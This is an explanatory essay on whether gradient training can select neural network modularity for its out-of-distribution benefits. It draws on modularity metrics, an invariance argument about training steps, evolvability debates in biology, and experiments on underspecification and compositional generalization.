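# Can the out-of-distribution benefits of modularity shape what gradient training selects?

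## Modules, training loss and the question of what training selects

A neural network is modular to the degree that its computation splits into parts that interact strongly within themselves and only weakly with each other. A network that does the same job without such a split is called entangled. Engineers build most complicated machines out of modules, so that a mechanic can replace the brakes without redesigning the engine, and organisms are similarly divided into organs such as hearts, lungs and livers. A neural network, by contrast, is trained by an automatic procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network performs well on examples, without anyone designing its parts. It is an open question whether this procedure tends to produce modules, and why it would. People often answer that modular networks cope better with unfamiliar situations, but the procedure adjusts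 the network according to its performance on the training examples, so this benefit does not by itself explain why training would produce modules.

### How training adjusts a network

A neural network is a function from inputs to outputs, made of many simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, adds a constant (its bias), and passes the result through a fixed function to further units. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, which one can write together as a single list, θ. The loss, L(θ), is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples, for instance the average squared error; a perfect fit has a loss of zero. Training starts from random parameters and repeats one operation many times, the gradient step:

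$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

The gradient ∇L gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. The step moves all the parameters a short distance, set by η, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

Saying that training "selects" a structure is shorthand for saying that many parameter settings would fit the examples, and training ends up at settings with that structure more often than at the others. Unlike natural selection, which acts on a population, gradient training usually changes a single network over time.

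The training distribution gives the probability of each possible training example. An input or task is out of distribution (OOD) when its probability under the training distribution is zero or close to zero. Suppose a network receives two digits, a and b, and must learn from examples to output f(a) + g(b), where f and g are fixed functions. Training covers 90 of the 100 possible pairs, and (3, 7) is one of the ten left out. That pair is out of distribution even though both digits appear in other training pairs.

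A modular network for this two-digit task computes f(a) in one part and g(b) in another, then adds them. Its training data included a = 3 and b = 7 in other pairs, which is enough for it to get (3, 7) right. The examples don't determine how a constant is split between f and g, but the split doesn't affect the sum. Succeeding on new combinations of parts that each appeared in training is called compositional generalization. An entangled network might instead store ninety separate answers. It would also have zero training loss, but its answer to (3, 7) could be anything.

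### Modularity in the wiring

Researchers use "modularity" for two properties that are easily confused. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) distinguishes them. Structural modularity is the degree to which a network's connections form clusters, with dense connections within clusters and sparse connections between them. Functional modularity is the degree to which the network's parts do specialized, distinct jobs, whether or not those parts match the clusters.

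The usual score for the structural kind, Q, comes from research on social, biological and other networks. Clauset, Newman and Moore (2004), in *Finding community structure in very large networks*, show that one can add it up group by group:

$$Q = \sum_{c}\left(\frac{m_c}{m} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^{2}\right)$$

The sum runs over the groups c into which the nodes are divided. The network has m connections, of which m<sub>c</sub> lie inside group c, so the first term is the share of all connections that are inside the group. Each connection has two ends, so there are 2m ends, of which d<sub>c</sub> are at nodes in group c. The squared term is the share of connections we would expect inside the group if we cut every connection in half and rejoined the ends at random, keeping the number of connections at each node the same.

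Without that subtraction the score would be useless, because putting all the nodes into one group would give the highest value, 1. Q is zero when the groups hold no more connections than random wiring would put there. Clauset and colleagues treat a value above about 0.3 as a good sign of real group structure. The maximum Q depends on the number of groups. Béna and Goodman (2021) point out in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* that it is 1 − 1/g for g groups of equal size, so a network with two equal modules cannot score above 0.5.

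A very small network for the two-digit task reaches that ceiling. Input a feeds two hidden units (units between input and output), which both feed an output for f(a). Input b feeds two other hidden units, which both feed an output for g(b), and the final addition is done elsewhere. The network has eight nodes and eight connections, and no connection crosses between the halves. For two groups with equally many connection ends, the formula reduces to the share of connections inside the groups minus one half, which here gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

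The weights in a real network differ in size and sign, but the formula only counts connections, so a researcher has to choose how to turn weights into connection strengths. The groups aren't known in advance either, so researchers normally search for the division with the highest Q. Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced the score in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, where they warned that grouping algorithms divide even completely random networks. A raw Q therefore means little until one compares it with the Q of similar random networks.

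### Modularity in the computation

In the functional sense, a network is modular if changing one part of the input, or disabling one part of the network, affects only the matching part of the computation. In the two-digit task, changing a should not change the network's value for g(b), and disabling the units that compute f should leave the computation of g unchanged.

Neuroscientists use a strict version of this test called double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. The test relies on intervention because correlations can mislead. If most training pairs consisted of two equal digits, activity in the two halves of the network would be correlated even with no signal passing between them, and a researcher who looked only at correlations would wrongly infer that the halves were linked.

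The two senses can conflict even in the eight-node network. We can add a connection from input a to each of the two hidden units that serve b, with weight +w to one and −w to the other. If b contributes s₁ and s₂ to those units, and the units pass on their sums unchanged, they now hold s₁ + wa and s₂ − wa. The output unit adds these and gets s₁ + s₂, so the value for g(b) is as independent of a as it was before. But Q falls from 0.5 to 0.3, because only eight of the ten connections now lie inside the groups. With nonlinear units, the cancellation is exact only over the range where both behave linearly. A unit whose bias keeps it permanently at zero also makes Q misleading, since its connections count towards Q but carry nothing.

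Each of the two hidden units in this example responds to both digits, but their sum responds only to b. Whether someone would call the network entangled therefore depends on whether they inspect the units individually or in the right combination.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such combinations in trained networks. One experiment used recurrent networks (networks that feed their own activity back in at each time step) trained on eleven cognitive tasks. It focused on two tasks with no computation in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. The researchers disabled candidate parts of the networks and scored how cleanly this separated the two abilities. In networks whose units use the tanh function, which flattens out at both ends, sets of individual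 neurons scored 0.00. Applying a rotation first, so that a part could be a set of weighted combinations of neurons, raised the score to 0.37, and a more flexible linear map raised it to 0.47.

The search was optimized to make each part sufficient for its own task, which is some reason for suspicion, but the result was also tested by ablation (switching the parts off) on held-out data. The separation is also partial. Networks with a different type of unit, softplus, reached 0.70 under the same flexible map and 0.59 with plain sets of neurons. Still, the gap between 0.00 and 0.47 in the same kind of network is large, so finding no specialized neurons is weak evidence that the computation is entangled.

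A network's wiring can also be modular when its computation is not. Béna and Goodman (2021) built networks from two dense halves of 100 neurons each, showed each half a picture of one handwritten digit, and varied the fraction p of possible connections between the halves. The network had to report one digit or the other, depending on whether the two had the same parity (both odd or both even). Each half needed to send the other only one bit, so the task was well suited to specialization. With directed connections, this design has Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)). At Q = 0.35, above the usual rule-of-thumb threshold, the halves showed little or no specialization. On two of the three measures, specialization began to rise only beyond Q = 0.49, when fewer than one in a hundred of the possible cross-connections remained.

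The 2025 version, which used smaller halves of 25 neurons, again found only weak specialization at Q above 0.4. It came from the same team and used much the same toy network, so it adds less evidence than a second laboratory's result would. The experimenters also imposed these clusters, and clusters that form during training might track function better. Still, a high Q does not guarantee functional modules, and the hoped-for benefits of modularity, such as right answers on unseen pairs, depend on modules being functional.

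### Where the question comes from

Biologists asked what produces modules before machine learning researchers did. John Wentworth, an AI alignment theorist, brought the question to alignment research in *Evolution of Modularity* (2019), a post based on a chapter of a textbook by the systems biologist Uri Alon. Organisms are modular at many scales. For example, biologists can make bacteria follow different chemicals by swapping their receptor circuits, and can turn a fly's antennae into legs by manipulating particular genes.

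Simulated evolution, by contrast, often uses a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of candidate designs against a goal, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. When the goal stays fixed, the designs usually work but are disorganized inside. *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (Kashtan and Alon, 2005) starts from the same observation, that standard models of evolution typically produce highly non-modular networks. This happens even when a task divides neatly into parts. The review *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes networks evolved to recognize patterns on an eight-pixel "retina", a task that can be solved by judging the left and right sides separately and then combining the results. Selection for performance alone produced non-modular networks, which were also slow to adapt to new environments.

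These simulations must lack something present in nature. Wentworth, following Kashtan and Alon, suggests it is goals in which some parts keep changing. He supports this with an exception to modularity, the ribosome, which makes the cell's proteins. Its job hardly ever varies, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. Other biologists point to the resources that connections use.

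*Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*, a paper on simulated evolution, sorts the biological explanations for modularity into two classes. In one, modularity spreads because it brings an advantage, such as robustness or the ability to evolve quickly. In the other, it has no advantage of its own and arises as a side effect of how evolution proceeds. The first class does not carry over easily to gradient training, because a training run on a fixed set of examples never exposes the network to a new environment. Lineages of organisms do meet new environments, and those that cannot cope die out, so the ability to handle novelty affects which designs survive.

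Wentworth later proposed a general programme for such questions in *Selection Theorems* (2021). A selection theorem says that any system that performs well under certain conditions must have a certain structure. His standard example is the family of coherence theorems, about agents that accept or refuse bets. If no alternative strategy would do at least as well as the agent's in every case and better in some, then the agent acts as if it had probabilities and a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) and maximized expected utility. The theorems do not involve evolution or training, so any conclusion about which agents actually arise needs a separate premise, that some process eliminates agents whose strategies could be improved on in this way.

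Such a theorem can concern all optimal systems, most of them, or only those that stay near-optimal when their parameters shift a little. The choice matters for modularity because the network that memorizes ninety answers is optimal on its training examples, so no theorem can show that every optimum of that loss is modular.

A research team at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, with Wentworth as mentor, looked for selection theorems about modularity. In *Selection Theorems: Modularity*, CallumMcDougall (2022) writes that the aim was to find out how to measure modularity and which factors select for it in a variety of learned systems.

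One reason to study this question is that modular networks are easier to check and edit. An engineer can check a modular network on the two-digit task by testing ten values of f, ten values of g and the addition, but would have to test all hundred pairs in an entangled network. With six digits, there are sixty values to test in the modular network and a million combinations in the entangled one. Correcting g in a modular network leaves f unchanged, but in an entangled network it may spoil answers that nobody thought to recheck. The AI systems that people want to inspect and correct are far larger, and someone who knew which training conditions lead to modules could arrange those conditions in advance.

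People value modular networks largely for how they handle inputs that never occurred in training. But a gradient step depends only on the loss over training inputs. If training still produces modules, something that acts on the network during training must cause them, and the benefit on unfamiliar inputs is a side effect.

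## Why training cannot reward a benefit it never measures

Even if modular networks do give better answers on unfamiliar inputs, an argument with four premises shows that this can't be why training produces them:

1. Each training step depends only on the network's current parameters, the settings of the training program and the training examples in that step.
2. The correct answers to out-of-distribution inputs are none of these things, so they could be different without any training step being different.
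3. Whether a network succeeds on out-of-distribution inputs depends on what the correct answers there are.
4. If something could vary in any way without making a difference to a process, it is not a cause of what the process produces.

Therefore, even if a structure helps a model succeed on out-of-distribution inputs, that benefit cannot be the reason training produced it.

### The proof

The "settings" include everything the programmer fixes in advance: the step size, the number of steps, any penalty on large weights, and the seed, a number from which the program generates all its random choices. Write s for the settings, θ<sub>t</sub> for the parameters after t steps, B<sub>t</sub> for the examples in the next step and U for the update rule. Then

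$$\theta_{t+1} = U(\theta_t,\, s,\, B_t)$$

Suppose two worlds have the same training examples, but the correct answers to all other inputs differ in any way. If the same program trains a network in each world from the same starting parameters, the two networks remain identical throughout training, because every step applies the same rule to the same parameters and examples. They end with the same weights, outputs and Q score, and disabling the same part has the same effect on both. Only their scores on unfamiliar inputs differ, because those scores compare the same outputs with different correct answers.

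The premise that each step depends only on parameters, settings and examples holds despite most complications of real training. Many programs keep running averages of past gradients, but these come from earlier steps, so we can count them as part of θ<sub>t</sub>. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, takes its random numbers from the seed. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the network's behaviour affects which examples it gets. For example, an agent in a maze learns only about the rooms it enters, and the proof still covers the rooms it never enters during training.

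An exception arises when a researcher tests several trained networks on unfamiliar inputs and keeps the best one. The correct answers to those inputs then affect which network the researcher keeps, but they don't affect the gradient steps.

The premise that nobody would notice a change in the other answers during training can fail, because an out-of-distribution input may have a tiny probability instead of none. Suppose a group of inputs has a total probability of one in a million. In a run of 100,000 examples, there is about a 90 percent chance that none of them appears, and then the proof applies exactly. In a run of a billion examples, about a thousand of them appear, so they should not be called out of distribution for that run, however unusual they look.

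The last premise, about causes, relies on changing one set of answers while holding the other fixed. This is a common way to test causes, though it may seem artificial here because the same rule usually produces the training answers and all the others. For example, a barometer falls before a storm, but moving its needle doesn't change the weather, so we know the barometer doesn't cause the storm. Air pressure causes both the falling reading and the storm. Similarly, a rule in the world can shape what a network learns, but only through the training examples.

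### The two-digit task with twenty pairs missing

We can make the two-digit task small enough to count every possibility. The answer is now only the last digit of f(a) + g(b), so each pair has ten possible answers. Training covers 80 of the 100 pairs. It leaves out the 20 in which b is four or five steps above a, counting from 9 back round to 0, so (3, 7) and (3, 8) are missing. Each value of a and each value of b still appears in eight training pairs. The network has one output for each possible answer, and the loss is the average squared difference between the ten outputs and their targets, which are 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others.

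A factored solution works out f(a) and g(b) separately and adds them, as a modular network would. Only one function of this form fits all 80 training pairs, and we can work out its answers to the missing pairs by hand. Suppose the training answers are 4 for (3, 6), 9 for (5, 7) and 1 for (5, 6). If we add the first two and subtract the third, g(6) and f(5) cancel and leave f(3) + g(7). The result is 4 + 9 − 1 = 12, so the factored answer to (3, 7) is 12 modulo 10, or 2.

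A lookup table fits the 80 training pairs equally well, and its entry for each of the other 20 pairs can take any of 10 values. So 10<sup>20</sup> functions fit the data perfectly, and exactly one of them is factored. A network that computes any of these functions exactly has zero loss and zero gradient, so gradient descent on this loss won't move it to another.

Suppose we now add one to the correct answer for each missing pair, with 9 becoming 0, so that the right answer to (3, 7) is now 3. The factored solution goes from getting all twenty missing pairs right to getting them all wrong, while one of the lookup tables now gets them all right. But the training file still contains the same 80 lines, so a rerun with the same seed gives the same network. Parallel hardware can introduce small rounding differences, but these don't depend on the missing answers either. If the original run produced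 two clean modules, so does the rerun, even though the modules now cause twenty errors. Their success on the missing pairs therefore can't explain why they appeared in the original run.

Every network, modular or not, gets an average of two out of twenty right across all 10<sup>20</sup> ways of labelling the missing pairs. So the advantage of the factored solution depends partly on the world. People who expect modular networks to handle novelty better are assuming that the parts of the world work the same way in new combinations. That is often a good assumption, but the loss on the 80 training pairs does not test it.

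### Three kinds of loss

It is easy to reply that training obviously rewards generalization, since trained networks do well on examples they have never seen. To assess this reply we need to separate three quantities. Let ℓ(θ; x, y) be the loss on a single input x with correct answer y:

$$\hat{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)\qquad L_P(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\ell(\theta;x,y)\qquad L_Q(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

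The training-set loss, L̂, is the average loss over the n training examples. The expected loss, L<sub>P</sub>, is the average loss over fresh examples from the training distribution P. The out-of-distribution loss, L<sub>Q</sub>, is the average loss over a distribution Q of out-of-distribution inputs.

In the two-digit task, L̂ and L<sub>P</sub> are the same if the training set contains each of the 80 pairs once and P makes them equally likely. They differ if the training set contains only 60 of the 80. A lookup table can then have zero training-set loss but get a quarter of fresh examples wrong.

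Whether training measures L<sub>P</sub> depends on whether it reuses examples. In single-pass training, the program draws a fresh example for each step and never returns to it. The current parameters don't yet depend on that example, so the gradient it gives is, on average, the gradient of the expected loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\ell(\theta_t;x_t,y_t)\mid\theta_t\right]=\nabla L_P(\theta_t)$$

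In single-pass training, each step in effect tests the model on unseen examples. A lookup table that has stored 60 pairs will fail on any of the other 20. So this training can favour a structure because it handles new examples well, as long as they come from P.

From the second pass over a fixed training set onward, however, earlier steps have already fitted the parameters to the same examples, and the average gradient over the set is the gradient of L̂. Once the lookup table has all 60 answers right, this gradient is zero, and further passes add no information about the other 20 pairs. Noise or a penalty on large weights may still push the network towards a solution that generalizes, but the program has not measured how well that solution generalizes.

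Neither procedure estimates L<sub>Q</sub>. If we change the correct answers for pairs that P can produce, later steps of a single-pass run will often change, but if we change them only for pairs that P never produces, no step of any run changes.

So the reply is right about fresh examples from a familiar source. This matters for large language models, which developers often train on extremely varied text that the model sees only once or a few times. Much of what looks like success on unfamiliar inputs may be a low L<sub>P</sub> for a very broad P. The invariance proof does not rule out training that directly rewards modules for that kind of success.

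### Selection of and selection for

The proof rules out direct selection for the out-of-distribution benefit, in which training favours a structure because this benefit lowers the training loss. It still allows indirect selection, in which training favours the structure for some other reason and the benefit is a side effect.

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *of* things from selection *for* a property. He describes a toy that contains balls of several sizes, with a different colour for each size, and a series of levels with smaller and smaller holes. When a child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls, which are green, reach the bottom. There is selection *of* green balls, because they get through, but selection *for* small size, because size is what lets them through. Repainting the balls would not change which ones reach the bottom.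 Changing the answers to the missing pairs is the same kind of test, and it shows that success on those pairs, like colour, is not what training selects for.

In the toy, being green and being small go together because someone made it that way. If training tends to produce networks that do well on unfamiliar inputs, that success must be similarly linked to something that does affect the training run. In the two-digit task, one candidate is simplicity. The factored solution needs twenty stored values, ten for f and ten for g, so a method biased toward short descriptions would favour it over a table of 80. Another candidate is breadth of training data, and Aran Nayebi has proved theorems about when the training tasks are varied enough to require modular structure.

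Such a link requires the unfamiliar inputs to have something in common with the training examples. The philosophical paper *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) makes this point in terms of patterns in data. An out-of-distribution input normally shares some of its patterns with the training data, as (3, 7) shares its digits with other pairs. If it shared none, a correct answer would be "a stroke of luck" that nobody could credit to the model. This seems right, and it limits what any indirect route can achieve, because no training method makes a network reliable on inputs whose answers have no connection with the training examples.

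### Can evolution select for evolvability?

Biologists have had much the same argument about evolvability, a lineage's capacity to produce useful heritable variation. An organism built from modules may be easier to improve, because a mutation can change one part without damaging the rest. But that advantage comes later, and natural selection acts on which organisms survive and reproduce now.

Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg gave an influential account of the advantage in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (1996). They argued that how likely a mutation is to help depends on how genes map onto traits, and that this mapping can itself evolve. The mapping might become modular when selection favors change in one group of traits while keeping the others as they are. In that case modularity has an immediate benefit, because mutations that disturb the other traits do harm right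 away.

Michael Lynch was much more sceptical in *The Frailty of Adaptive Hypotheses for the Origins of Organismal Complexity* (2007). He argued that non-adaptive processes, such as mutation and random drift, could explain much biological complexity, and that biologists were too quick to treat features like modularity and evolvability as products of selection. In *Is Evolvability Evolvable?* (2008), Massimo Pigliucci distinguished whether evolvability changes over time from whether the change is due to selection or is a by-product of evolution. One can therefore accept that evolvability changes and still doubt that selection favoured it as such.

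Competition between lineages could favor modularity for its benefits after the environment changes. Suppose two lineages are equally fit today and the environment changes every hundred generations. If the modular lineage adapts faster after each change, it will tend to replace the other. This mechanism is fragile, though. If modularity also reduces the number of offspring by 1 percent in each generation, the modular lineage's size relative to its rival falls to about 37 percent of its starting value before the first change arrives. Even if the modular lineage wins, it does so because of how it coped with past changes, and it will do well in the next change only if that change resembles the earlier ones.

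This mechanism needs rival lineages and a changing environment, and gradient training on a fixed set of examples has neither. The evolutionary argument might apply when the training goals change or when developers compare many networks. But it does not support the idea that an ordinary training run favours modules because they would help in situations the run never includes.

### Does modularity arise because it generalizes?

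According to one popular explanation of modules, dropout and penalties on large weights make networks both more modular and better at generalizing. On this account, modularity helps networks generalize, so a process that selects for generalization also selects for modularity.

Penalties may well produce modules that improve generalization. The invariance proof is compatible with this, because generalization is the last effect in that causal chain. The argument's final step, that training selects for generalization, requires a selection mechanism. Single-pass training can provide one for fresh examples from the training distribution, but no gradient step selects for generalization to out-of-distribution inputs.

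Even if networks were selected for generalization, modular ones might remain uncommon. Suppose that one in a thousand of the networks that fit the training data is modular, and that all the modular networks generalize but only 1 percent of the entangled ones do. Keeping only the networks that generalize raises the modular share from 0.1 percent to about 9 percent, so most of the remaining networks are still entangled. The outcome depends on how many non-modular networks also generalize, which those who give this explanation rarely estimate.

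### Equal training scores, different behaviour

The proof shows that success on unfamiliar inputs plays no part in training, but it doesn't establish how much networks with equal training success differ on such inputs. In experiments they often do differ, though they might all behave alike if every training run had the same inductive bias (whatever makes a training method prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well).

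The best-known example uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On new examples from the training distribution, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. The researchers then tested them on sentence pairs that swap the subject and object. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor," but a model that uses the common shortcut of answering "yes" whenever two sentences contain the same words will get this pair wrong. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66 percent and averaged 19, while guessing would give 50.

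The variation was large only on some kinds of sentence. When the first sentence was passive ("The senators were helped by the managers", which doesn't imply "The senators helped the managers"), all 100 runs scored 4 percent or less. The training data was in principle compatible with both the right and the wrong solution, but every run ended up with the same wrong one. Inductive bias can therefore determine which solution training finds when the loss doesn't, and that solution can be a bad one.

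McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima (settings from which every small change raises the loss) that training is equally likely to reach, so the one a run ends in is a matter of chance. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports from later work on the same 100 models that the runs that learned to use syntax and the runs that relied on the shortcut lie in separate basins, or low regions, of the loss.

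D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average duration of infection D. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 per day with D = 2 days both give growth of 0.2 per day. But by the standard formula for the model's peak, about 30 percent of the population is infected at once in the first case, and under 5 percent in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast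 depended on the starting value of D.

They also found the problem in large image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, with different random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images it was 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and the models that did better on ordinary images did not reliably do better on pixelated ones. Accuracy varied much less between copies under other changes, such as altered brightness, where the standard deviation was 0.3 points.

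D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between training and later use. As an example of such a conflict, they cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks helped on the training data, so training rewarded the network for using them. Training could work against modularity in the same way. If a few extra connections between modules lower the training loss slightly, gradient steps will tend to add them, regardless of how they affect performance elsewhere.

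These systems are old, but newer experiments give similar results. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports on 278 models that differed only in their pretraining seeds. They reached similar pretraining losses but behaved very differently on unfamiliar inputs after fine-tuning on a new task. Runs that never generalized fit the new task as well as runs that did. In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned each of seven pretrained models fourteen times. Results varied much less across these repeats than across pretraining seeds, except for models near the boundary between success and failure. This fits a 2019 guess by McCoy and colleagues that repeating the pretraining would make the differences larger.

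The closest experiment to the two-digit task is in *Complexity Induction* (2026), where a network learned to name combinations of colour and shape. In every run with standard labels, its accuracy was above 99 percent on the ten training combinations and zero on the unseen ones. It behaved like a lookup table, perhaps partly because of the labels. If each combination has its own output, as the per-class scores suggest, then every training example teaches the network to keep the outputs for unseen combinations at zero. With "mixed" labels, average accuracy rose to 71 percent on red circles and 57 percent on yellow triangles, both absent from training. Individual runs ranged from below 10 percent to above 90, depending on the starting weights.

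None of these experiments measured modularity, so they show only that the training loss doesn't determine how a network behaves on unfamiliar data. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by examining networks' internals. The researchers trained hundreds of Transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) on simple tasks where several rules fit the training data perfectly. Patterns in how a network weighted parts of its input, observed only on familiar data, predicted which rule it would follow on unfamiliar data. So networks with the same training score can differ internally in observable ways that correlate with their behaviour on unfamiliar data. The link isn't simply causal, however, because when the researchers disabled these patterns, they found that some of them worked against the rule they predicted.

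Grammar experiments show most clearly what can decide which rule a network learns. A network that turns statements into questions can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into the right question, but only the second rule works for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained networks on ambiguous questions like the first, with 50 runs for each version of the training data. Every run scored 100 percent on new ambiguous questions. On unambiguous questions like the second, the runs that stabilized ended at either 0 or 100 percent.

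Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that making the networks larger did not remove this split. With three layers, most of their 80 runs scored around 70 percent on the unambiguous questions, so they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, the networks were more consistent, but different seeds still led to different rules, with most runs scoring 100 percent and some scoring 0.

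Qin and colleagues changed the outcome by changing a different part of the training data, the statements their networks learned to copy alongside the questions. When none of these statements had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing" above, none of the 50 runs learned the correct rule for questions, but the runs strongly favoured that rule when every statement had one. The question examples were the same in both cases, so the copied statements made the difference.

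## When the training data cover enough to require modular structure

When researchers changed the statements that the grammar networks copied, the networks learned a different rule for questions. Training data can therefore determine how a network answers inputs that the data never contain. Broad data can determine the answer to an unfamiliar-looking input in two ways. The input may occur somewhere in training, in which case the loss directly measures success on it. Or it may never occur, but the answers that do occur leave only one possible answer to it, which can happen only if the functions the network can compute are restricted in some way.

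The training data constrain the function a network computes, which is different from how the network is built. A function factors if it combines simpler functions of separate inputs, as f(a) + g(b) does. A table of 100 stored answers can compute f(a) + g(b) exactly, but no part of the table corresponds to f or g.

### Nineteen pairs can fix a hundred answers

Suppose a model can only compute sums of the form f(a) + g(b). We can see which sets of training pairs fix all its answers by drawing ten points for the values of a, ten for the values of b, and a line joining the two values in each training pair. The earlier calculation of f(3) + g(7) followed a path from a = 3 to b = 6, then to a = 5, then to b = 7. Alternately adding and subtracting the answers along this path cancelled every term except f(3) and g(7). This works for any path from an a-point to a b-point, so the training pairs fix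 all 100 answers if paths connect all the points.

With no lines, the 20 points form 20 separate groups. Each new line merges at most two groups into one, so we need at least 19 lines to be left with a single group. Nineteen are enough if we choose them well. One choice is every pair in which a = 0 or b = 0. If y(a, b) is the correct answer for a pair, then

$$f(a)+g(b) = y(a,0)+y(0,b)-y(0,0)$$

The same argument for m digits gives 9m + 1 examples, so 55 well-chosen examples can determine the answers for all one million combinations of six digits.

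The number of pairs matters less than how they connect. Suppose a = 0 only appears with b = 0, and b = 0 only with a = 0, while the other digits appear in all 81 of their combinations. Training then covers 82 pairs and includes every digit. But we can add any nonzero constant to f(0) and subtract it from g(0) without changing any training answer, and this changes the model's answer to each of the 18 missing pairs. Training on just 19 pairs chosen to connect all the digits would have prevented this.

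Training on only some of the pairs never determines the rest of an unrestricted table. With single-digit answers, ten tables still fit any 99 of the 100 pairs, and training on all 100 leaves nothing to generalize to. The restriction to sums is therefore as necessary as the data, and it has to come from the network's architecture or from an inductive bias, such as a preference for simple functions.

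Training on all 100 pairs rules out every function except the factored one. But the loss depends only on a network's outputs, so a modular network and an entangled network that both compute this function have the same loss on any data. If broad data lead to modules, they must do so by affecting which of these networks training reaches.

### Models with the right form built in

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, extended this reasoning from sums to a much larger class of functions:

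$$f(z_1,\dots,z_K) = C\big(\varphi_1(z_1),\dots,\varphi_K(z_K)\big)$$

Each z<sub>k</sub> describes one component, φ<sub>k</sub> turns that description into the component's contribution, and C combines the contributions. In the main example, a picture of two sprites (simple coloured shapes), φ<sub>1</sub> and φ<sub>2</sub> each draw one sprite, and C lays one drawing over the other.

The training pictures covered the same cross-shaped set of combinations as the 19 pairs, with one sprite keeping its standard appearance while the other varied. An ordinary network learned to reproduce these pictures almost perfectly from the descriptions but failed on new combinations of the same sprites.

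The researchers then proved that, under certain conditions, a model that matches the training pictures must also match all the new combinations. The model has to use the same C as the process that generated the data. The training pictures must include every component value that occurs in the new combinations and show enough of each one. If the sprite in front always hides the same part of the one behind, adding more such pictures won't reveal the hidden part. The theorem also requires smooth functions and one point at which the model's components already agree with the true ones, though the experiments succeeded without anyone supplying such a point.

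The proof is a continuous version of the two-digit calculation. When C is a sum, a small change in z<sub>1</sub> with z<sub>2</sub> fixed changes the output only through φ<sub>1</sub>. The training data therefore determine how fast φ<sub>1</sub> changes at each value of z<sub>1</sub>, and adding up these changes recovers φ<sub>1</sub> apart from a constant.

The theorem depends heavily on the model having the right C. As Wiedemer and colleagues point out, every function fits their definition trivially, because C can be the entire function while each φ<sub>k</sub> passes its input through unchanged. In that case, giving the model the right C gives it the whole function. The theorem is informative when C is much simpler than the components, as with the sprites, but even then the designer has chosen how the model divides up the problem, and the model learns only the components from the data.

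*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes an experiment in which the network also had to learn the combining step. The targets were functions of the form χ(ψ<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>) + ψ<sub>2</sub>(x<sub>2</sub>)), and the modular network processed its two inputs in separate blocks before combining them. It generalized far outside the training distribution. When the target was a Gaussian (a bell-shaped function), each block learned a quadratic function of its input, corresponding to one part of the Gaussian's exponent. A fully connected network of reasonable size can represent the same functions. But the experimenters separated the blocks before training, so the result is evidence about what modules do once they exist.

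### Finding modules that nobody labels

In the two-digit task, the network at least sees which digits it has received. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, studied a harder case in which the learner doesn't know which modules a task involves. They used a "teacher" network to generate tasks and trained a "student" network to imitate it. The teacher has M modules, each of which is a matrix of weights Θ<sup>(m)</sup>. For each task, a list of numbers z picks out a few modules and sets their strengths, and the teacher adds them up to get the weights for that task:

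$$W(z)=\sum_{m=1}^{M} z^{(m)}\,\Theta^{(m)} \qquad\qquad \text{output}=\mathbf{a}^{\top}\psi\big(W(z)\,x\big)$$

Here x is the input, ψ is the fixed function that each hidden unit applies, and **a** holds the output weights, which all tasks share. A network that produces the weights of another network in this way is called a hypernetwork. The student was also a hypernetwork, but it was trained only on inputs and outputs, not z.

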